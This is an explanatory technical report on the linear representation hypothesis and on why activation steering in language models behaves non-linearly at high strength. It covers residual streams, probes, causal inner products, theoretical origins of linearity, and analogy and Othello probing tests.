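# Linear representation of concepts in language models, and why activation steering fails at high strength

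## Activations, concept directions and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state to make it more flattering, for instance, or more likely to refuse a request. The method relies on the observation that many concepts (properties of text or behaviour, such as sentiment or truthfulness) seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of internal states. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this observation. If it holds for a concept, moving the internal state further in that concept's direction should strengthen the concept in the output, and for modest changes it often does. With larger changes, the effect may level off or weaken, and eventually the quality of the text drops.

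### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that many steering experiments use. The model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, each a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

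A layer does not overwrite the result of the layer before it. It computes something from that result and adds the answer on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the resulting running sum, the residual stream, as the total of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer makes two additions. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself:

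$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this whole process in two equations.

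Since the stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 13 is still in the total at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. This makes steering by addition plausible, but it doesn't make the effect proportional to the added vector. Changing the activation at layer 13 changes the input to layer 14, whose feed-forward network and rescaling step are both non-linear. Layer 14's own contribution therefore changes too, in no simple relation to the added vector, and the same happens at each later layer. The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against inferring proportionality from the sum. It accepts that additive interventions work to some extent, but argues that this is an experimental finding that can't be deduced from the architecture.

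### Dot products and projections

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. When one of the vectors has length 1, the dot product is also the projection, which is how far the other vector extends in that direction.

With two dimensions instead of 4,096, the concept direction could be $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and the activation could be $h = (2, 1)$. Then $u \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the activation lies 2 units along the concept direction. Subtracting $2u$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $u$ and so has a projection of zero. Any activation can be split this way into a part along the concept direction and a part perpendicular to it. Researchers often also report cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, or about 0.89 here. Cosine similarity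 runs from −1 to 1 and measures only agreement in direction, whereas the projection also scales with the activation's length.

### Finding a direction from examples

To estimate $u$, researchers collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't, run the model on both sets, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token position.

The difference-in-means vector is the average activation of the positive set minus the average of the negative set, $v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that an example is positive as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predictions match the labels as well as possible, and $w$ then serves as the direction. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*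 (2026) compares both methods with a third, the support vector machine. All three score an activation by a dot product $w \cdot h$ and differ only in how they compute $w$.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a situation in which logistic regression misses the direction that a person would call the right one. For example, suppose truth lies along $(1, 0)$ and some unrelated property of the statements lies along $(1, 1)$. Two true statements have activations $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and two false ones have $(-1, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The means are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so their difference, $(4, 0)$, points along truth. When a straight line can separate the data perfectly, logistic regression converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which here is $(1, -1)$. This direction is an excellent classifier. Both true statements score 2 and both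 false ones score −2, because the unrelated property doesn't affect the score. But $(1, -1)$ equals two steps along truth minus one step along the other property, so adding it to an activation changes both.

A direction that works well for detecting a concept isn't necessarily the best one to add when steering. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2 models, difference-in-means probes classified true and false statements about as well as other probes, but the difference-in-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output. This is a good reason to use difference-in-means vectors for steering, as most steering research does.

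The standard method comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used multiple-choice questions with one answer showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, one question for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. They ran each question twice, once ending in the letter of each answer, took the difference between the activations at that letter, and averaged the differences over many questions to get the steering vector. The subtraction cancels everything the two versions share but leaves accidental differences, most obviously the letter itself. If "A" were always the corrigible answer, the vector would partly represent the letter "A". Tan and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering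 Vectors* (2024), therefore randomised which letter went with which answer.

Concept vectors can also be computed without paired questions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions, so the "afraid" vector captures how stories about fear differ from the average emotion story, rather than from stories about an opposite emotion. They also removed from the vectors the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text, because the vectors had picked up some of that variation.

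### The steering equation

Steering itself is one line:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength; a negative $\alpha$ pushes the activation away from the concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that researchers have put far more effort into choosing $v$ than $\alpha$, even though a value of $\alpha$ that is too small leaves the behaviour unchanged and one that is too large ruins the output.

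Steering also requires choosing the layers and token positions at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with $\alpha$ at 1 and −1. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They added the vector at every token position after the prompt, while Tan and colleagues added it only at the last position. In a test of the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers at once, but only on the words that named certain activities.

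The units of $\alpha$ vary just as much. If $v$ is a raw difference in means, then $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by exactly the gap between the two groups. In the truth example, it moves the average false statement at $(-2, 0)$ to the average true one at $(2, 0)$. At $\alpha = 2$ the same statement lands at $(6, 0)$, twice as far out as any of the four real examples. Sofroniew and colleagues instead state strength relative to the average length of an activation at that layer, with typical values around 0.5. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales a vector of length 1 by a factor of each token's own activation length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) explains that such conventions are needed because the residual stream's typical size changes with depth and from model to model, so a raw $\alpha$ of 2 may be a small change in one layer or model and a large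 change in another.

At the layer where the steering vector is added, the shift in the projection is proportional to the steering strength. In the earlier example, $h = (2, 1)$ has a projection of 2. Adding $3u$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose projection is 5, and adding $6u$ gives a projection of 8. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs the projection minus 4 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. It outputs 0 without steering, 1 at strength 3, and 4 at strength 6. Doubling the strength from 3 to 6 therefore quadruples the neuron's output, even though the concept direction is flawless.

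The projection after steering depends on its starting value as well as on $\alpha$. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises plain addition because it ignores how strongly a prompt already brings out the behaviour. For example, adding 3 to the projection moves one prompt from 2 to 5 and another from 6 to 9.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks. With only two dimensions and five rarely active concepts, training arranged the five directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also shows up at about 0.31 on each neighbour's direction. Researchers call this error interference. It is milder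 in large spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can also filter out much of the interference if few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each entry in the list has its own direction in activation space, and researchers hope that each stands for a single concept. The entries often seem to, but researchers still dispute whether they are the concepts the model itself uses (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

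### Three meanings of "intensity"

Papers on steering use "intensity" and "strength" loosely for three quantities that don't always change together. The first is how strongly a text expresses a concept, which a human reader or a second model can rate. The second is how far an activation projects onto the concept direction, which describes the model's internal state while it processes that text. The third is the steering strength $\alpha$, a number the experimenter picks.

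The projection onto a concept vector sometimes changes in step with the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. According to Anthropic's summary, as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the projection onto the "afraid" vector just before the model's reply rose and the projection onto the "calm" vector fell. Since the wording hardly changed, the projections must depend on what the message means and not just on its vocabulary.

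A larger projection does not always mean that the text contains more of the concept. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it can mean this for a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness. For a concept that doesn't, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they suggest that the size of the projection reflects how prominent the input makes the bridge for predicting the next token. The location of a high projection can also mislead. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that when a passage contained an emotion word, the projection tended to peak elsewhere.

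Steering strength is further removed still. A frightening message raises the projection onto "afraid" and changes a great deal else in the activation along with it. Adding $\alpha v$ raises the projection and changes only what lies along $v$. It can also reach values that no text produces. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers fixed the sparse-autoencoder entry for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its natural maximum, and the model, asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. (Strictly, this sets a value where the steering equation adds one, but the excess is the same in kind.)

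The question for the rest of this report is when doubling $\alpha$ doubles the change in the model's behaviour, and over what range of $\alpha$. Where this holds, the response curve, a plot of measured behaviour against steering strength, is straight. Three points can be enough to show that part of a curve isn't straight. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For corrigibility it was 0.45 at $\alpha = -1$, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at $\alpha = 1$, so the increase from steering up was about twice the decrease from steering down. For refusal the values were 0.56, 0.78 and 0.86, so steering down had the larger effect. For sycophancy they were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. Any such curve has to flatten somewhere because a probability can't exceed 1, but that limit doesn't explain why sycophancy fell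 from 0.63 to 0.60.

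## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use the phrase "a model represents a concept as a direction" for several different claims. Some of these claims imply nothing about steering strength, so whether doubling the strength should double the effect depends on which claim they mean.

### From word vectors to activations

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "queen" minus "king" roughly equalled "woman" minus "man". The difference works as a gender vector, since adding it to "king" gives a point near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from this result and points out that such results depended heavily on the test. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of analogy questions on one benchmark and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

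The current formulation comes from the 2022 paper on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. By the survey's count, 2 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 did in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear tool, such as a probe or a steering vector, without testing it.

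### Strong and weak versions

The 2022 formulation doesn't specify whether it covers all concepts or only some. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, separates the two readings. On the strong reading, every concept a network uses corresponds to a direction. A single counterexample refutes this, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Braun words the strong version more loosely, as "all or the vast majority" of concepts, which a single exception can't refute.

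The weak reading is only that some concepts correspond to directions. One well-established case makes it true, and after that no failure with another concept counts against it. For this reason Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. It's also of little use for steering. A researcher who wants to make a particular model more corrigible needs to know whether corrigibility has a direction in that model, and finding a direction for sentiment in another model doesn't establish that.

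### What a direction might do

Braun lists several distinct properties that "a concept has a direction" can refer to. The weakest is linearity, which means that in some contexts the concept correlates with the activation's projection onto the direction. Universality means that the same direction works across contexts and languages. Scalability means that the strength of the concept rises with the size of the projection. Disentanglement means that different concepts have perpendicular directions, so that changing one concept does not change the others. Decomposability means that an activation splits into independent elementary concepts.

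For steering strength, the gap between linearity and scalability matters most. Suppose a probe scores film reviews by their projections, which are 3 for a lukewarm review, 5 for a warm one, 4 for an ecstatic one, and below −3 for every unfavourable one. A threshold at zero sorts all the reviews correctly, but the ecstatic review scores lower than the warm one, so there is no reason to expect that pushing an activation from 4 to 5 would make a review more enthusiastic. A probe can thus classify yes-or-no labels perfectly even if the size of the projection doesn't track the strength of the concept at all. Researchers need examples with graded labels to test whether it does.

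Scalability requires only that the concept get stronger as the projection increases, not that it do so proportionally, and Braun expects the strength to level off beyond some point that depends on the model. He concludes that the full claim, that all concepts have directions with these properties, is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that many directions scale over a useful range.

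### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes how reading a concept relates to changing it. It treats a concept as something that can vary in the next word while everything else stays the same. Gender, for example, corresponds to pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both languages at once.

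Their analysis concerns the model's last step. Each token $y$ has its own vector $\gamma(y)$, which is a row of the final matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final activation $h$ (after the last rescaling):

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,h \cdot \gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,h \cdot \gamma(y')}}$$

According to the subspace version of the hypothesis, $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, $\gamma_{\text{gender}}$. This version fails for a concept if the differences point in unrelated directions. Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and found that it failed for one of them, the relation between a thing and its part.

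The measurement version says that a linear function of the activation predicts the concept. It would fail if no such function did. At the final layer it follows from the subspace version, because the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = a \, (h \cdot \gamma_{\text{gender}}), \qquad a > 0$$

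The factor $a$ varies from pair to pair, but the direction stays the same. So $\gamma_{\text{gender}}$ is a linear probe that needs no training. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained gender probe might partly measure language, and $\gamma_{\text{gender}}$ avoids this problem.

The intervention version says that adding some vector $\lambda_{\text{gender}}$ to the activation changes the gender of the next word and leaves every causally separable concept alone. It fails if the vector doesn't change the gender, or if it changes the language too. Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha \lambda_{\text{gender}}$ in the equation above adds $\alpha a \, (\lambda_{\text{gender}} \cdot \gamma_{\text{gender}})$ to the log-odds. The vector therefore has to meet two conditions:

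$$\lambda_{\text{gender}} \cdot \gamma_{\text{gender}} > 0, \qquad \lambda_{\text{gender}} \cdot \gamma_{Z} = 0 \ \text{ for every separable concept } Z$$

If it meets both, doubling $\alpha$ exactly doubles the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king". This linear relationship is proven for log-odds but not for probabilities.

### The causal inner product

Using $\gamma_{\text{gender}}$ as $\lambda_{\text{gender}}$ doesn't always work, because adding it to the activation can change other concepts too. Suppose a model has only four words and two dimensions, with "king" at $(0,0)$, "queen" at $(1,0)$, "roi" at $(1,1)$ and "reine" at $(2,1)$. The gender vector is $(1,0)$ and the language vector is $(1,1)$. Adding $(1,0)$ to the activation raises the four logits by 0, 1, 1 and 2, which favours French words as well as feminine ones. Adding $(1,-1)$ raises them by 0, 1, 0 and 1, which changes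 only gender. The vector needed to change gender points in a different direction from the one used to read it, because the gender and language vectors are 45 degrees apart.

Training doesn't determine that angle. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every activation by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the logits as they were:

$$(A^{-\top} h) \cdot (A \gamma) = h \cdot \gamma$$

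In the four-word model, let $A$ subtract the second coordinate from the first. "Roi" moves to $(0,1)$ and "reine" to $(1,1)$. The gender and language vectors become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are perpendicular. The model's output hasn't changed. The training loss depends only on the output, so it is the same for both arrangements. The cosine similarity of two concept directions therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

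Park and colleagues therefore choose a different way of measuring angles. An inner product generalises the dot product by placing a matrix between the two vectors, $\langle u, v \rangle = u^{\top} M v$, where $M$ is symmetric and gives every non-zero vector a positive product with itself. They call an inner product causal if all causally separable concepts are perpendicular under it, so that $\gamma_W^{\top} M \gamma_Z = 0$ for any such concepts $W$ and $Z$. Now let $\lambda_W = M \gamma_W$. Both conditions for an intervention follow at once:

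$$\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = \gamma_W^{\top} M \gamma_Z = 0, \qquad \lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W = \gamma_W^{\top} M \gamma_W > 0$$

Multiplying by $M$ turns the vector used to measure a concept into the vector used to change it, which is how the causal inner product unifies the three versions of the hypothesis. After a suitable change of coordinates, the two vectors are the same, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the resulting space for both contexts and tokens.

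It remains to find $M$. Park and colleagues assume that if someone draws a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals next to nothing about its gender. In terms of the vectors, the scores $\lambda_W \cdot \gamma(y)$ and $\lambda_Z \cdot \gamma(y)$ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, this means

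$$\lambda_W^{\top} \, \text{Cov}(\gamma) \, \lambda_Z = \gamma_W^{\top} M \, \text{Cov}(\gamma) \, M \gamma_Z = 0$$

Setting $M = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ reduces the middle part to $M$, and the equation becomes the perpendicularity condition that $M$ had to satisfy anyway. For the four-word vocabulary,

$$\text{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

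which is the direction $(1,-1)$ again. Other choices of $M$ also fit the assumption, and Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle for picking one. They use the inverse covariance because it has a simple formula.

In LLaMA-2, most of the concept pairs tested were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Better evidence for the theory is that adding $\lambda_{\text{gender}}$ in LLaMA-2 raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without raising that of "King" relative to "king".

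The larger limitation is that the whole derivation rests on the softmax equation, which holds only for the activation that the model multiplies by its final matrix. Researchers usually steer at a much earlier layer, and the theory doesn't describe what the later layers do to the added vector. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work, and Lee and colleagues criticise the habit of citing Park's theorems to support claims about those layers.

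The theory also requires pairs of single tokens. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so the theory doesn't cover truthfulness. Even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, because the words differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender. A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, covers concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, but it too applies only to the last layer.

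### Why training might produce directions

A language model is trained to predict the next token, an objective that does not explicitly require it to represent concepts as directions. Several theorists have tried to show that linear structure follows from this objective.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use a simplified model of language in which each context settles some binary concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, which the next token, "king" or "queen", then settles.

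Their first argument uses contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model gives the same odds of the feminine word over the masculine one in all of these contexts, for every pair of words. Then $h \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$ and $h \cdot (\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man}))$ are the same number for the activation $h$ from any of these contexts. The two difference vectors are therefore equal up to a vector orthogonal to all of these activations. Equal odds are a strong assumption, though. The assumption holds if all concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they aren't.

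The second argument uses contexts that determine the next word's gender. If the word has to be feminine, the correct probability of "king" is zero, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" should be infinite. Training can't reach infinity, so it keeps lengthening the difference between the two token vectors. Under gradient descent, the usual training procedure, this difference approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between feminine and masculine contexts, as in logistic regression on perfectly separable data. The same contexts apply to "woman" and "man", so the two differences end up parallel. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, from a suitable starting point, the difference between the context vectors aligns with them. This would help explain why the ordinary dot product often gives sensible results even though the loss doesn't favour it.

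The proof by Jiang and colleagues covers only part of training, using a simplified loss and two contexts, one for each value of the concept. Their model has a freely adjustable vector for each context and each token, with no layers in between. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, contexts and tokens were also aligned, but less strongly. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because abstract concepts need more than one dimension.

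*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) considers two models that assign the same probability to every next token in every context. If the activations and the token vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, the activations of one model are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, which keeps parallel vectors parallel. The paper extends the argument to models of different sizes by considering only the part of the activation that affects the output. Under suitable conditions, linear properties then hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. The theorem explains why linearity could recur from model to model, but not why it occurs at all. It also assumes identical predictions, and two real models never agree exactly.

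Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, go further and derive what the activation contains. They assume that a set of discrete concepts $c$ generates the text, that training has succeeded completely, and that the text nearly determines which concepts are behind it. The final activation is then approximately

$$h(x) \approx A \, \big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of all possible combinations of concepts, given the text so far. Their result also requires a set of tokens, one more than the number of dimensions, that reveal similarly little about the concepts when taken on their own. That is easy to accept for "the" and harder for "queen", and a model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,097 of them.

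If Liu and colleagues are right, a concept direction represents how probable the concept is given the text, which can differ from how intense it is. A mildly annoyed letter and a furious one may both leave no doubt that the writer is angry. A probe for anger would then work well on both letters, but it wouldn't necessarily give the furious one a higher score.

All these arguments concern the final layer, but Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, at intermediate layers. Most of the non-linear representations in the studies they review are in the last layer. They list this mismatch as an open problem, and the theory does not yet explain the linearity that steering relies on.

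### Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the linear representation hypothesis is true in general. A claim becomes testable once it names a model, a location in that model, a concept and a distribution of texts. Two papers on "gender", for example, may study different things, such as the difference between "king" and "queen" or bias in sentences about nurses. How a concept is defined can also change the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones, but were 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

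Their definition has two parts. The first concerns the formation of a representation. Let $h^{(l)}(x)$ be the activation at location $l$ for text $x$, and $y_f(x)$ the correct label for concept $f$. The model represents the concept linearly at that location if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ predict the label well enough over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \ell_f\big(W h^{(l)}(x) + b, \; y_f(x)\big) \Big] \le \varepsilon$$

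Here $\ell_f$ measures the prediction error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average error that the researcher accepts. The second part is that the model uses the representation, which means that a specified intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. A probe can support only the first part, because an activation may contain information that has no effect downstream.

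With yes-or-no labels, the first part of the definition doesn't test magnitude, so the film-review probe passes. If the labels are intensity ratings and $\ell_f$ is squared error, the first part requires strength to be linearly readable, and the same probe may fail. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also needs a justification, since almost any concept would pass with a large one. The second part requires the output to change in the right way but doesn't specify how the change grows with $\alpha$, so a concept can satisfy both parts even if its response curve isn't a straight line. Someone who expects proportional steering has to add that to the claim and state the range of strengths over which it should hold.

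### Which representations count as the same

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates they ignore. Two sets of activations may differ only in their coordinates, like the two versions of the four-word model. A claim about the representation, rather than one set of coordinates, therefore has to specify which of these differences to ignore, in addition to its model, location, concept and texts.

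This matters for steering vectors and probes, which are lists of the same length and which researchers often compare or use in place of each other. Suppose both equal $(1,1)$, and someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation. The steering vector is a difference between activations, so it becomes $(2,1)$. To keep giving the same scores, the probe must become $(0.5,1)$. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine similarity has dropped from 1 to 0.8. Whether the two "point the same way" therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the representation, unless rescaling a coordinate counts as changing the representation itself.

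Yao and colleagues describe three main options in terms of groups, which are collections of transformations that can be combined and undone:

| Changes that a claim ignores | What it can still assert |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift (affine group) | Differences are parallel; a concept occupies a certain number of dimensions |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and shifts (similarity group) | The above, plus angles and cosine similarities |
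| Rotations, reflections and shifts (isometry group) | The above, plus lengths and distances |

A claim that stays true under more changes to the representation is stronger, but it can refer to fewer quantities. Any statement about how far an intervention moves an activation belongs in the last row. Yao and colleagues find that researchers often switch rows in their analyses without saying so. In a well-known study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues used one difference-in-means vector in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed its direction from activations, where its length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, and the study reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the two uses rely on different claims about that direction.

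Attention compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, by their dot products. In ordinary dot-product attention, transforming the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. But it can change the angle between two keys, so that angle isn't a property of what the model computes. This transformation leaves the residual stream untouched, so it doesn't rule out statements about angles there.

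One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is a fact about only one training run until someone shows that it recurs in others. The objection is strong for steering, because a response curve measured on Llama 2 describes Llama 2, whatever coordinates an equivalent model might have had. The reply matters when someone expects a steering strength taken from one model to have the same effect in another.

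## How linearity is tested, and what the tests show

The definition that Lee and colleagues propose has two parts, that the linear structure is there and that the model uses it. Analogy tests and probes address the first part, and interventions address the second.

### Analogy tests

The oldest test turns the arithmetic on "king" and "queen" into questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". For a known pair $a$ and $b$ and a new word $c$, the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $c - a + b$:

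$$\hat{d} = \underset{d \,\in\, V \setminus \{a, b, c\}}{\arg\max} \; \cos(d, \; c - a + b)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. The formula rules out the three words in the question as answers.

GloVe's score of 75% came from the popular Google test, which covers few kinds of relation. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that it has only 15, and that more than half of its questions about meaning concern just one, between countries and capitals. They built a broader test with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each, and 99,200 questions. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4% on the Google test but 28.5% on the new one, so poor training doesn't explain the low score.

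Accuracy also varied widely by type of question. With a second kind of word vector, built from counts of which words occur together, the method solved 77% of the questions about capitals and 71% of those about regular plurals, but practically none about animals and their shelters, such as "fox" and "den".

Gladkova and colleagues note that a low score may mean either that the vectors don't contain the relation or that they contain it in a form that subtraction and addition can't retrieve. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) therefore questions whether success on analogies measures the quality of word vectors.

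High scores can mislead too. If $b - a$ is short compared with the distances between words, the word closest to $c - a + b$ may be $c$ itself. Since the formula excludes $c$, it then returns the word nearest to $c$. This may explain a typical mistake that Gladkova and colleagues report, "cherry is to red as potato is to potatoes". On a question about plurals, returning the nearest word in this way would have counted as a correct answer.

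### Linear probes and the Othello board

Probes need labelled examples instead of word pairs, and they work at any layer. A linear probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the concept can be read from that layer's activations with a linear function. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or encoded non-linearly, so researchers often train a non-linear probe on the same activations for comparison.

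The best-known comparison of linear and non-linear probes uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal next. The model was not given the rules or a description of the board, but non-linear probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

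*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but instead labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Method | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
| Always guessing the square's most common state | 62% |
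| Linear probe: black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear probe: black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear probe: mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

To see how both linear results can be true of the same activations, let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. On a plot of $m$ against $t$, black discs are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and white discs are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates the two colours, but a non-linear probe can compute the product. Activations can therefore have one direction for ownership and another for turn without having one for colour.

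The ceiling of 75% fits this account. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore score roughly 75%. After the first attention step, a linear probe could in fact separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

The result therefore depended on which concept the researchers tested. This flexibility risks misleading them, because a researcher who tries enough ways of relabelling the data may find one that a linear probe can read. But there are independent reasons for using the labels "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which found almost the same accuracies, points out that the rule for legal moves depends only on whose disc is where. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, that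 attended only to one player's moves.

### Controls for probes

A linear probe has one adjustable weight per dimension, so it can easily overfit when examples are scarce. With 400 examples and 1,024 dimensions, some set of weights will normally fit any assignment of labels perfectly, even a random one. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. Researchers instead test the probe on held-out examples, and they train a second probe on randomly permuted labels. If the second probe also beats chance on held-out examples, the procedure is leaking information.

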